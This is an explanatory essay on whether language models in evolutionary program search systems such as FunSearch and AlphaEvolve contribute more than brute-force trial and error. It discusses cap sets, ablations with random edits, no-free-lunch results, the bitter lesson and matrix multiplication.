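# Whether language-model proposers make evolutionary program search more than brute force

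## How does evolutionary program search with a language model work?

Evolutionary program search looks for computer programs that do a task well by repeatedly changing existing programs, running the new versions to score them, and building on the better ones. Since 2023, several groups have used large language models to write the changes. The best-known examples are FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, and people disagree about what the language model contributes to them. Google DeepMind (2023) said FunSearch had made the first discoveries in open problems in the mathematical sciences using a large language model. IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and physics, went further in a post on a re-implementation, saying that it learns mathematical structure as well as searching for it. A sceptic can reply that trying millions of programs and keeping the best will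 eventually produce something good, and that the model may be little more than a convenient source of code that runs.

### Genetic programming

Evolutionary program search is older than language models. In genetic programming, which John Koza made popular in the early 1990s, a computer keeps a population of programs and gives each a numerical score called its fitness. It is more likely to pick high-scoring programs as parents, and it makes offspring from them in two ways. Mutation replaces a random piece of a program with another random piece, so `x + y` might become `x * y` or `x + 3`. Crossover replaces a piece of one parent with a piece of the other. The offspring join the next generation, and the cycle repeats until some program is good enough or time runs out.

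When the location and content of each edit are random, they don't depend on what the program is for, so any direction in the search comes from the selection that follows.

FunSearch keeps the selection step of genetic programming but uses a language model to edit the programs. The proposer is the part of the loop that writes new candidate programs, and the evaluator is the code that runs a candidate and returns its score. The proposer in genetic programming is a fixed set of random edits, while in FunSearch it is a model trained on a great deal of human-written code. The model can do the work of mutation and crossover at once because it is given more than one earlier program and can combine parts of them. The technique can also be used outside mathematics. *Materials science in the era of large language models*, a review, discusses FunSearch alongside Eureka, which evolves reward functions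 (the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns) in much the same way.

### Cap sets and the skeleton

FunSearch became known for its work on the cap set problem, which concerns the 3ⁿ vectors of length *n* whose entries are 0, 1 or 2. Three different vectors form a line if their entries in each position are all the same or all different, or equivalently, if they sum to zero modulo 3 in every position. A cap set is a collection of vectors that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for each *n*.

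The card game Set is the case *n* = 4. Each card has four features with three possible values each, a "set" is a line, and at most 20 cards can lie on the table without one. For *n* from 1 to 6, the largest cap sets have 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112 points. A computer can check a proposed cap set quickly, but finding a large one is hard because the number of possible collections grows very rapidly with *n*.

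FunSearch does not ask the model for a list of vectors. A person first writes a program that builds a cap set greedily, and leaves one function in it open to change. In outline:

```
def build(n):
    pool = all vectors of length n over {0, 1, 2}
    rank the pool by priority(v, n), highest first
    chosen = empty
    while pool is not empty:
        move the top vector v from pool to chosen
        delete from pool whatever forms a line
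            with v and an earlier choice
    return chosen

def priority(v, n):       # only this part evolves
    return 0.0
```

The skeleton, which is fixed, guarantees that the result is a valid cap set whatever the model writes, so the evaluator only has to count the vectors. The search is therefore for a good ranking.

The starting function ranks all vectors equally, so the skeleton takes them in dictionary order. A little algebra shows that this selects exactly the 2ⁿ vectors that contain no 2. In two dimensions this gives 4 vectors, which is the maximum. In eight dimensions it gives 256, half the size of FunSearch's record-setting cap set of 512 vectors.

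An evolved function looks quite different. Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the *Nature* paper that introduced FunSearch, print one that produces a cap set of 1,082 vectors in nine dimensions. Its formula comes to

priority = −27·*a* + 27·*b* + 9·*c* + 9·*d* + *e*,

where every letter stands for a number modulo 3:

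- *a* is the count of nonzero entries among the first six;
- *b* is twice the count among the first three;
- *c* is the count in the whole vector;
- *d* is the sum of products of the first three entries with the next three;
- *e* is the number of the first three entries that equal the last one.

This formula visibly treats the nine coordinates as three blocks of three, but it is not obvious that it would make a good cap set. Its five terms take three values each, so it can assign at most 243 different priorities to the 19,683 vectors, and the skeleton's tie-breaking still decides much of the order. The function also receives no information about which vectors the skeleton has already chosen. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such simple rankings work so well, and got no improvement when they let programs use the current state of the set in more elaborate ways.

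### One cycle of FunSearch

FunSearch begins with the user's starting function in its database. In each cycle, it draws two stored versions of `priority`, puts the worse one first, and renames them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. Below them it writes the opening line of a new function, `priority_v2`, and a one-line description calling it an improved version of `priority_v1`. The language model continues this text as it would any unfinished code file. Because the new function is described as an improvement and the two earlier versions are ordered from worse to better, a plausible continuation is a function that improves on both.

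The model writes four continuations for each prompt, sampled with enough randomness that they usually differ. An evaluator puts each new function into the skeleton and runs it in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. Each run is limited by default to 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory, or to 120 seconds and 5 GB for the admissible sets described below. FunSearch discards a program that crashes, exceeds its limits, gives an invalid result or merely calls one of the earlier versions. It stores every other program with its score.

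The search does not retrain the model. The database stores what the search has found so far, but the model receives only the two programs in the prompt, so it has no record of the thousands of failed attempts.

Each FunSearch prompt contains two existing programs, and the choice of programs matters a good deal. FunSearch keeps ten populations, called islands. Both programs in a prompt come from the same island, and the new programs the model writes from them go back to it. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. The search can therefore explore different ideas on different islands for hours before the weaker islands are replaced, whereas a single population might soon fill up with variants of one early success.

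Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on all test inputs. It then draws a group with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's score and *T* is a "temperature" that falls from 0.1 towards zero over 30,000 stored programs, then jumps back. If the score is the size of the set, as in the pseudocode, a group with one more vector than another is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn, even at the highest temperature. Within the chosen group, FunSearch favours shorter programs. This works against bloat, the tendency of genetic programming to build up useless code, and makes the results easier for people to read.

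The cycle runs in parallel, by default with 15 samplers and 140 evaluators. On one of the harder problems, FunSearch needed about two million programs. Despite this scale, Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the cost of such a run at only $800 to $1,400 on rented machines with an open model.

### Admissible sets and the score

That harder problem concerns admissible sets, and several later experiments use it as their test. Admissible sets are one of the smaller ingredients from which mathematicians build cap sets in high dimensions. A large admissible set gives a lower bound on how fast the biggest cap sets grow with *n*.

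An admissible set is again a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2, under two conditions:

1. For any two different vectors *x* and *y*, in either order, some position has a 0 in *x* and a nonzero entry in *y*.
2. For any three different vectors, some position holds the entries 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2, in any order.

The vectors 002, 020 and 200 form a small example. The vectors 112, 121 and 211 fail the first condition because they contain no zeros.

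The usual problem gives every vector the same number of nonzero entries, called its weight *w*. Two vectors of equal weight satisfy the first condition only if their nonzero entries are in different sets of positions, so a set can contain at most one vector for each way of choosing *w* of the *n* positions. A set that reaches this limit is called full-size and is written *I*(*n*,*w*). The standard test is *I*(15,10), which has 3,003 vectors.

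The score in these experiments is the number of vectors in the program's best set minus that limit. A score of 0, the highest possible, means that the program built a full-size *I*(15,10). A score of −100, or "100 points below full size", means that its best set had 2,903 vectors.

The score rises in uneven steps because the skeleton for *I*(15,10) builds only symmetric sets. It cuts each vector into five blocks of three, and whenever it accepts a vector, it also accepts every version made by rotating the entries within blocks. One choice can therefore add anything from 3 to 243 vectors. The definitions imply that a full-size set takes 101 such choices, 20 of which are worth 81 points each, so a program 81 points below full size may have missed only one choice. Closing the last gap to zero can require getting just one or two choices right, and the difference in score between two runs doesn't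 directly measure how much better one ranking is than the other.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve has the same loop with most of its limits lifted. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare it with FunSearch along roughly these lines:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code under change | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
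| Prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, problem description, scores and other feedback |
| Model | small code models | the strongest general models available |
| Scoring one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many machines at once |
| Programs per run | millions | thousands |
| Goals | one score | several scores together |

The user marks the blocks of a file that may change, and the rest is a fixed skeleton. The model can return a list of edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement, so it can change several parts of a long program without rewriting the rest. In 2025 the proposer was a pair of Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, supplied most of the suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.

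FunSearch and AlphaEvolve differ most in their prompts. FunSearch's prompt contains code with a few short comments, such as the name of the problem and the label "improved version". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, lists a plain-language description of the problem among the things a user provides, along with an initial program that is usually naive. Users can add equations or whole research papers. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the prompt asks for an idea to improve an image classifier, drawing on expert knowledge of optimization and machine learning. The model first writes that the network is too small and that AdamW, a standard training method, generally works better than the one in use. It then writes the edits that make these changes. This is textbook advice that a random edit could have matched only by chance.

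The drop from millions of programs to thousands doesn't by itself show that a better proposer needs fewer tries, because the computing spent on each program can differ greatly. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible for AlphaEvolve to spend around 100 hours of computing on evaluating a single program. The run that Romera-Paredes and colleagues priced used 160 evaluators for two days, or 7,680 evaluator-hours for two million programs. At 100 hours each, AlphaEvolve would use up those hours on about 77 programs. Most of its evaluations surely take far less computing, so 100 hours is an upper limit rather than a typical figure.

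For many of its mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a search program instead of a ranking function. Each program receives the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The program may test a huge number of candidates, none of which are included in the count of model samples. The system can therefore do a great deal of plain trial and error even when the model proposes only a few thousand programs.

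AlphaEvolve is not open source, but open systems have followed it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve among them, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which also uses islands.

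## What would make such a search more than brute force?

Brute force is search that succeeds by the number of tries, with proposals that carry no information about where good solutions lie. The plainest example is enumeration, which means listing every program up to some length and running them all. People who say that FunSearch or AlphaEvolve does more than this could mean any of four things:

1. The search needs fewer tries than enumeration.
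2. The proposals correlate with success, so the programs the proposer favours tend to score better than random ones.
3. That correlation comes from human knowledge, which the model absorbed from human text and code.
4. The proposer grasps this particular problem, and would write suitably different programs if the problem were different.

It is easy to slide from one claim to the next, but each can be true while the next is false.

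Genetic programming edits programs at random, but it can still need vastly fewer tries than enumeration because selection keeps the partial successes. Counting the programs a search runs before it reaches a given score therefore shows whether it beats enumeration, but not whether its proposals are better than random edits. To test that, an experimenter has to hold the selection fixed, give a language model and a random editor the same parent programs, and compare how often each produces an improvement.

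Proposals can also correlate with success without drawing on human knowledge. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, learned which chess moves to consider by playing against itself, and a program generator could similarly learn from its own scored attempts. A model that knows only how to write valid Python is a borderline case. It will beat random edits that often crash, and it learned Python from people, but that knowledge is hardly insight into cap sets. The most direct way to test whether proposals draw on human knowledge would be to change what the model has read, for example by comparing models trained with and without mathematical text. Looking for the winning idea in older publications is easier but less conclusive, since a match may be a coincidence and finding no match may only mean that the idea is hard to find.

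A model can draw on human knowledge without grasping the problem. AlphaEvolve's proposal to enlarge an image classifier and train it with AdamW, for example, would suit many image classifiers. To test whether a model grasps the problem, an experimenter could change one line of the problem description, so that cap sets must avoid a different pattern of three vectors, and change the evaluator to match. A model that grasps the problem should change its functions in ways that raise the score under the new rule, while one that relies on general habits will keep writing much the same functions. FunSearch's prompt includes so little about the problem that a model would have little chance of passing this test.

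### Counting tries

Suppose each proposal has the same probability *p* of improving the program, whatever happened before. Let *E* be the expected number of proposals until the first improvement. The search makes one proposal, and with probability 1 − *p* that proposal fails and the search is back where it started, so *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

A better proposer has a higher probability *p* of success on each try. If *p* is *p*ₘ for the model and *p*ᵣ for random edits, the model's advantage is log₂(*p*ₘ/*p*ᵣ) bits, and each bit halves the expected number of tries. Raising *p* from 1/1,000 to 1/10 is an advantage of about 6.6 bits.

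Now take a program that needs ten improvements. The search can either wait for one proposal that contains all ten, or keep each improvement as it comes and build on it:

| Expected tries | *p* = 1/1,000 per step | *p* = 1/10 per step |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps at once | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Keeping each gain | 10,000 | 100 |

At a million tries a second, 10³⁰ tries would take about two million times the age of the universe. A search that keeps each gain needs only 10,000 tries, even though its proposals are just as blind. That is far fewer than the two million programs FunSearch needed on one of its harder problems. Beating an enumeration that would take longer than the age of the universe therefore doesn't show that the language model helped. Testing that requires comparing the model's proposals with random edits under the same selection.

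In that comparison, the better proposer shortens the search by a factor of 100, and would do the same if the program needed fifty steps. Without selection, its advantage multiplies at every step and reaches a factor of 10²⁰, or 66 bits, after ten steps, so a good proposer matters most where selection can't help.

The figure of 10,000 assumes that taking one step does not make another harder, and that every step raises the score. In real runs, *p* usually falls as the program gets better and the easy improvements run out. Some steps may also raise the score only in combination. If two of the ten steps must arrive together, random edits need about a million tries for that pair and 1,008,000 in all. The better proposer needs 100 tries for the pair and 180 in all, so its advantage grows from 100-fold to 5,600-fold. Something like this may happen with the admissible set *I*(15,10), where a ranking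 can get closer to the right one without adding any vectors to the set.

The table also assumes that the steps must come in a fixed order. If they can come in any order, and each try has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding each missing step, random edits need only about 2,900 tries.

A model call also costs more than a random edit. If *c* is the cost of writing and running one program, the expected cost of an improvement is *c*/*p*, so the model is cheaper overall only if *p*ₘ/*p*ᵣ is larger than *c*ₘ/*c*ᵣ. Measured in bits, its advantage shrinks by log₂(*c*ₘ/*c*ᵣ). Suppose a random edit costs 1 unit and a model call costs 1,000. If running a program costs almost nothing, a model that needs 100 times fewer tries is still ten times more expensive. If running a program costs 1,000 units, each try costs 2,000 units with the model and 1,001 with random edits, and the model is about 50 times cheaper.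 A better proposer therefore saves more when programs are expensive to run, which is a reason to compare systems at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of tries.

### Blind variation and selective retention

Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about how much blind proposals followed by selection can achieve. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought consists of blind variation and selective retention, in which people produce ideas without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do. *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories of knowledge, quotes his claim that such a process is fundamental "to all genuine increases in knowledge". If he was right, mathematicians also propose ideas blindly, so blindness doesn't count against FunSearch.

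A lot depends on the word "blind". Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, concedes that Campbell never defined it precisely, although Simonton is the theory's most prolific defender. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, argues against the theory and separates three meanings:

- Variation is random if all variants are equally likely.
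- It is undirected if the factors that decide which variants survive have no influence on which ones appear.
- It is unjustified if nobody knows in advance whether a variant is any good.

Genetic mutation is undirected without being random, since some parts of a genome mutate more often than others.

Only the middle meaning helps much in judging language models. Their proposals are obviously not random, because some programs are far more likely than others, and obviously unjustified, because the search wouldn't need an evaluator if anyone knew which programs would score well. As Kronfeldner points out, anything short of perfect foresight is blind in the unjustified sense, so even a proposer that succeeded nine times in ten would count as blind.

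Biologists call variation directed only if its usefulness helps cause it. A useful mutation can be more common than a harmful one and still be undirected, as long as its usefulness is not the reason it is common. The same caution applies when a model's edits measurably outperform random ones. The model might favour modular arithmetic because it is frequent in the code it learned from, and modular arithmetic might happen to work well for building cap sets. The model's proposals would then correlate with success by luck. Campbell's critics believe that scientists do better because ideas that look useful for the problem at hand are more likely to occur to them, which is close to saying that the proposer understands the problem.

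Simonton treats blindness as a matter of degree instead. He rates an idea from 0 to 1 on how readily it comes to mind, how useful it proves, and how well the person knew beforehand that it would be useful. The idea's "sightedness" is the product of the three ratings. Its creativity is its usefulness multiplied by one minus each of the other two ratings. An idea rated 0.5, 1 and 0.5 scores 0.25 on both scales, so it is partly guided and partly blind. By this measure, the advice to try AdamW is very sighted and hardly creative. By definition, a highly creative idea must also be largely blind, and Simonton admits that this makes the theory look like a tautology.

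Campbell answered the objection that good searchers use guidance by arguing that guidance narrows the space, but anything new still has to come from blind trials within what is left. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post, quotes what he wrote about the Logic Theorist, an early program by Herbert Simon and colleagues for proving theorems in logic. The program kept any step that made its current formula more similar to the target and dropped the others. Campbell called such selectivity "already achieved wisdom of a more general sort" and denied that it could explain an innovative solution. It also made the program miss roundabout proofs that begin by moving away from the target.

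*The Principle of Blind Variation*, an essay that follows Campbell, holds that all knowledge goes back to blind variation and selection at some earlier stage. On this view, a language model is a large store of knowledge that was first gained by trial and error. Even if this is true, a search that draws on that knowledge differs from brute force, because someone who runs FunSearch does not have to repeat the trials that generations of programmers and mathematicians already made.

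### No free lunch

A proposer's *p* depends on the problem, and a result in optimization shows that no proposer can have a high *p* on every problem. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. It proves that, averaged over all these assignments, any two search algorithms perform equally well, including random search and even an algorithm that always moves towards worse scores.

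A small example shows why. If three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. A search finds a 1 on its first try in four of them, whichever candidate it picks. In the other four, the first score gives no information about the remaining two candidates, so the second try finds a 1 in two of those problems, again whichever it picks. Every search therefore finds a 1 within two tries on six of the eight problems.

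An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must therefore lose to it on others. Wolpert and Macready describe an algorithm's average performance as depending on how well "aligned" it is with the problems it is run on. So if a language model's proposals beat random edits, something must have aligned them with the problem. The theorem doesn't identify the source, which could be the model's training on human text, the person who designed the skeleton, or luck.

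The theorem does not make good general-purpose search impossible, because real problems are far from an even sample of all possible ones. In most of the possible assignments, the scores follow no pattern and can be described only by writing out the whole table, so it matters little if a method does worse than random search on them. But Wolpert and Macready caution against generalizing from good results on a few sample problems, and a success on cap sets is one such result.

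The no-free-lunch theorems leave out two things that matter for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. They compare algorithms only by the number of distinct candidates tried, so a function that a model writes a hundred times counts once, even though users pay for all hundred calls. They also cover only "black-box" algorithms, which learn about the problem solely from the scores of earlier candidates. A proposer that makes good use of the problem description in AlphaEvolve's prompt is no longer searching a black box, so the theorems don't limit how well it can do. Understanding the particular problem would therefore be worth more than general good habits, because habits that suit one problem will work poorly on another, whereas a proposer that understands the description can adapt to each.

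### Levin's universal search

In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a universal search that needs almost no knowledge of the problem, as long as a computer can check the solutions. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of *L* bits about 1/2ᴸ of the computing time. If that program would find and check a solution in *t* steps on its own, the whole search succeeds within roughly *t* × 2ᴸ steps. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, that is about a billion steps.

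The shares act as a prior, the probabilities a proposer assigns to programs before it has scored any of them. If a program has prior probability *P*, the search takes about *t*/*P* steps to succeed with it. A prior that gave the 20-bit program a probability of 1/1,000, instead of about one in a million, would cut the billion steps to a million, an advantage of about 10 bits on the same scale as before.

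Levin's prior favours short programs and includes no human knowledge of the problem, apart from whatever is built into the programming language. Its proposals still correlate with success whenever a short program solves the problem. For any fixed program that solves a whole class of problems, universal search is slower than that program by at most a constant factor, however large the problems get. But the constant is about 2ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. A ten-line function of 300 characters is 2,400 bits as plain text, so the constant would be about 2²⁴⁰⁰, which has more than 700 digits.

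A language model is useful as a prior because it puts most of its probability on text that looks like code. Suppose it needs just one bit per character. The same function then has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰, which is much better but still far too low to find the function by sampling, since 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits. Searches with language models still succeed because many different texts would do the job, so their total probability is what matters, and because the search can keep partial successes, as in the ten-step example. FunSearch puts its better programs in the prompt, which raises the probability of similar functions and makes the next step more likely than it would be under the model's original prior.

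### The bitter lesson

In this arithmetic, a better prior and more computing are interchangeable, but AI researchers have long disagreed about which to invest in. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods which exploit more computing eventually win. He cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers built in human knowledge that helped at first but later held them back, until search and learning on far more computing overtook their methods. After a chess computer defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, the researchers who had relied on human understanding of the game complained that "brute force" had won, and Sutton thought they were bad losers.

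By his standard, it is no insult to call a method brute force if it keeps improving as computing gets cheaper. It is harder to say whether a language model relies on computing or on human knowledge, since it learns on a massive scale but from human writing. The essay ends by asking for agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on the internet surely contains much of what people have discovered. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading of the essay, on which scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, on which methods that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computing. Language models look like a triumph for the lesson on the hard reading, but their dependence on human writing makes them a doubtful example of it on the soft one.

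Sutton addressed this question in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another human-knowledge approach that lost to a more scalable one. Patel suggested that imitating people might at least provide a good prior for later learning. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior has to be a belief about some truth, and that nothing in a conversation establishes the right thing to say. He granted that researchers could always start from human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but said this had always turned out badly in practice because they got locked into the human-knowledge approach.

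Sutton's objection to the word "prior" is much weaker for evolutionary program search, because the evaluator supplies the ground truth that a conversation lacks. He himself told Patel that mathematics is different because a system can have a goal there, such as finding a proof. His complaint that language models don't learn from what happens to them applies more directly, since FunSearch never retrains its model.

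Newer models learn from experience as well as from human knowledge, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some of a model's skill at proposing code may therefore come from its own trial and error. *Thoughts on Sutton*, Patel's later attempt to put Sutton's case as strongly as possible, counters that people build the environments in which this training happens, so even that learning is partly human in origin. I think this is only a partial answer, since a person can set an exercise without knowing the solution. Sutton's own examples also mix human knowledge with experience. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, a paper he wrote with David Silver cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics that combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning method.

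The historical argument can't settle the question for program search. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of research and need not hold for the next 70. One could test his prediction by removing the model trained on human text, using the saved compute for more tries or for learning from the scores, and seeing whether the results catch up.

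## Can search without a language model match the results?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested what the language model contributes to FunSearch by replacing it with a hand-written routine that edits programs at random. They kept the skeleton and the evolutionary search, and ran the test on the admissible set *I*(15,10). The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes the experiment.

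### Random edits in FunSearch

Each random edit adds a variable somewhere in the program and sets it to the result of a random operation. The operation can take two arguments (addition, multiplication, division, integer division, exponentiation or remainder) or one (reading an entry of an array, or any of 14 numerical functions such as the logarithm, the maximum and the square root). The arguments are existing variables or random constants. The routine also deletes each operation already in the program with probability 0.1. It may also swap a two-argument operation for another or change one of its arguments, each with probability 0.2.

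Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran each proposer five times. Two runs with Codey, the Google code model that FunSearch normally used, built a full-size set. No run with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, built one, but its sets were still large enough to improve the best lower bound then known on the growth of cap sets. The runs with random edits all fell at least 240 points short of full size, even after more than 50 million programs.

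Five runs per model are too few to rank the two models. If the models were equally good and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would be Codey's 22% of the time. The evidence against random edits is much stronger, because random edits ended far short after about 20 times as many tries.

The model's advantage was largest at the start. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a sceptical review of FunSearch, gives figures for the best Codey run that he obtained from the team:

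| Calls to the model | Points below full size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,161 |
| 840 | 468 |
| 88,548 | 75 |
| 1,732,100 | 0 |

Random edits needed more than a million programs to get within 800 points. The model got much further in 840 calls, so its early advantage was more than a thousandfold, or over 10 bits on the scale introduced earlier. A typical run would show a smaller advantage, because this was the model's best run of five. The model then used 95% of its calls to gain the last 75 points. That stretch looks much more like a long trial-and-error search, but random edits never got far enough to allow a comparison.

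Random edits cost less to produce than model calls, but searching with them would probably still cost more overall. If each program takes as long to run as in the two-million-program experiment priced earlier, 50 million programs would need about 192,000 evaluator-hours, compared with 7,680 for that experiment. Random edits would cost less overall only if the savings on model calls exceeded the cost of the extra evaluator-hours.

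The team adjusted the random-edit routine so that it could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and repeatedly had to add special cases and missing operations by hand. The routine therefore had help that the model never got, yet it still did worse. This may be partly because its list of operations contains no comparisons, conditions or loops. If a good program needs something that the list can't express, more tries won't produce it. The experiment may therefore partly measure how much of Python each proposer can write, rather than how well it chooses changes.

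The routine also edits one program at a time, without the crossover used in ordinary genetic programming. The lack of crossover probably matters less, because FunSearch still reached full size in one of five runs when each prompt contained only one program.

Even so, the team wrote that the random edits "exceeded our expectations" and credited the skeleton and the evolutionary search. If the best random run levelled off about 240 points short, it had closed almost four-fifths of the original gap. A single wrong choice could account for the rest, since one choice in this skeleton can make a difference of 243 vectors. Random edits followed by selection can therefore make much of the progress on this problem once people have set it up well.

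### Similar comparisons on other problems

Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMO-SR*, made the same kind of swap in symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of measurements. In their system, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, writes the form of the formula and a conventional optimizer fits the coefficients. They replaced the model's edits with the random mutations standard in genetic programming. Over five runs on each of two simulated oscillators, the model's edits led to clearly more accurate formulas than random mutations or a mixture of the two.

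This agrees with the FunSearch result, but the model had two advantages. Its prompt described the data as coming from a damped, driven oscillator and identified the position and velocity variables, information that a random edit can't use. The runs were also short, at 1,000 formulas in the system's main setting, which favours a proposer that starts with good guesses. Rossetti and colleagues applied the same limit of 1,000 evaluations to three established genetic programming systems, although those systems don't incur the expense of model calls.

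A comparison on a different task came out less favourably for the model. The Kalman filter, published in 1960, estimates the position and speed of a moving object from noisy measurements. It first predicts where the object should be, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. If the motion is linear and the noise follows a bell curve, no other method has a lower average error. Saketos, Kaltenbach and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models*, tried to rediscover the filter, and then to beat it where those assumptions fail. They compared a FunSearch-like system with genetic programming and with random search, which connects operations arbitrarily and never builds on earlier results. The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

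| Task | Language model | Genetic programming | Random search | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscover the prediction step | 0.9955 | 0.9951 | 1.0100 | 0.9951 |
| Rediscover the whole filter | 1.968 | 0.9952 | 1.209 | 0.9951 |
| Lopsided noise | 0.562 | 0.603 | 0.612 | 1.622 |
| Delayed measurements | 4.96 | 2.28 | 6.95 | 10.62 |
| Nonlinear motion | 0.806 | 0.876 | 0.959 | 1.024 |

In the first two tasks, the researchers gave the inputs meaningless names and left out any description, so that the model couldn't recall the filter from its training. It did worse than random search on the whole filter. Its error of 1.968 equals the error of the raw measurements in two of the later tasks, so its best program may have done little more than return the measurement. In the last three tasks, where the prompt explained the problem and the search started with the Kalman filter in its database,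 the model beat genetic programming twice and lost once.

These results suggest that the model gains a lot from knowing what the problem is, but the comparison was uneven. Saketos and colleagues ran the model-based search twice, on four graphics processors each time, and genetic programming fifteen times on 64 ordinary processors, with up to 72 hours for each run. Genetic programming produced 30,000 variants in every round. The model also had only 14 billion parameters, and the researchers suspect that a larger one would have done better.

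Genetic programming also worked from a very short list of building blocks, including addition, matrix multiplication and matrix inversion, which are the operations a Kalman filter needs. The list for FunSearch's random editor, by contrast, kept turning out to be incomplete. How well random edits work evidently depends on how well the person who writes the list already knows what form the answer will take. A language model needs no such list, so it saves people the work of writing one even on problems where it doesn't get a better score.

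### A SAT solver on admissible sets

Mathematicians also use search methods that don't evolve programs. One is a SAT solver, which looks for values of many yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of logical conditions. It works well for full-size admissible sets because the positions of their nonzero entries are known in advance, so the solver only has to determine whether each of these entries is a 1 or a 2.

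Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested CP-SAT, a leading solver. They split each problem into 1,024 parts by fixing ten variables in every possible way, and ran each part for at least 50 hours, or at least 51,200 hours in total. They also tried adding constraints from an earlier paper on cap sets, whose author found them by studying small examples and using "a healthy dose of educated guesswork". The table also includes the number of yes-or-no decisions, which follows from the definition.

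| Set | Decisions | SAT solver | FunSearch | SAT solver with handcrafted constraints | FunSearch with symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I*(9,5) | 630 | solved | solved | solved | solved |
| *I*(10,6) | 1,260 | failed | solved | solved | solved |
| *I*(11,7) | 2,310 | failed | solved | solved | solved |
| *I*(12,7) | 5,544 | failed | solved | failed | solved |
| *I*(15,10) | 30,030 | failed | failed | failed | solved |

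Without handcrafted constraints, FunSearch clearly scales better than the solver. A short program can set thousands of entries at once, while the solver has to set each one separately. The constraints let the solver handle problems two sizes larger, but FunSearch reaches larger sizes even without them.

The last row is harder to interpret, since FunSearch also failed on *I*(15,10) until people restricted it to symmetric sets. The comparison doesn't include a solver with the same restriction, which makes the problem far smaller. Choosing 101 vectors then determines the whole set, and a block without zeros has to repeat a single value, because rotating it would otherwise produce two vectors with nonzero entries in the same positions. This leaves 610 yes-or-no decisions, slightly fewer than for *I*(9,5), which the solver handled without help. The number of decisions is only a rough guide to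 difficulty, but the solver might well find a full-size *I*(15,10) with the symmetry built in. But a mathematician discovered the symmetry by reading FunSearch's programs for a smaller set, so the solver's result would depend partly on FunSearch.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method recursively to 4×4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49.

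The number 48 is older than AlphaEvolve if the matrices contain ordinary numbers. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a trick that rests on the identity

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂.

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so a program can compute them once per row or column and reuse them. For 4×4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. But the identity assumes that *a*₂*b*₂ equals *b*₂*a*₂, which fails when the entries are matrices. The methods of Strassen and AlphaEvolve don't need this assumption, so a program can apply either method recursively to blocks of large matrices. The number of multiplications for *n*×*n* matrices then grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.807 with Strassen's method and 2.792 with AlphaEvolve's.

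AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system from 2022 that used reinforcement learning and no language model, had already beaten 49 with a method of this stronger kind. Its method needs 47 multiplications but works only in arithmetic modulo 2. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method, from May 2025, works for real and complex numbers.

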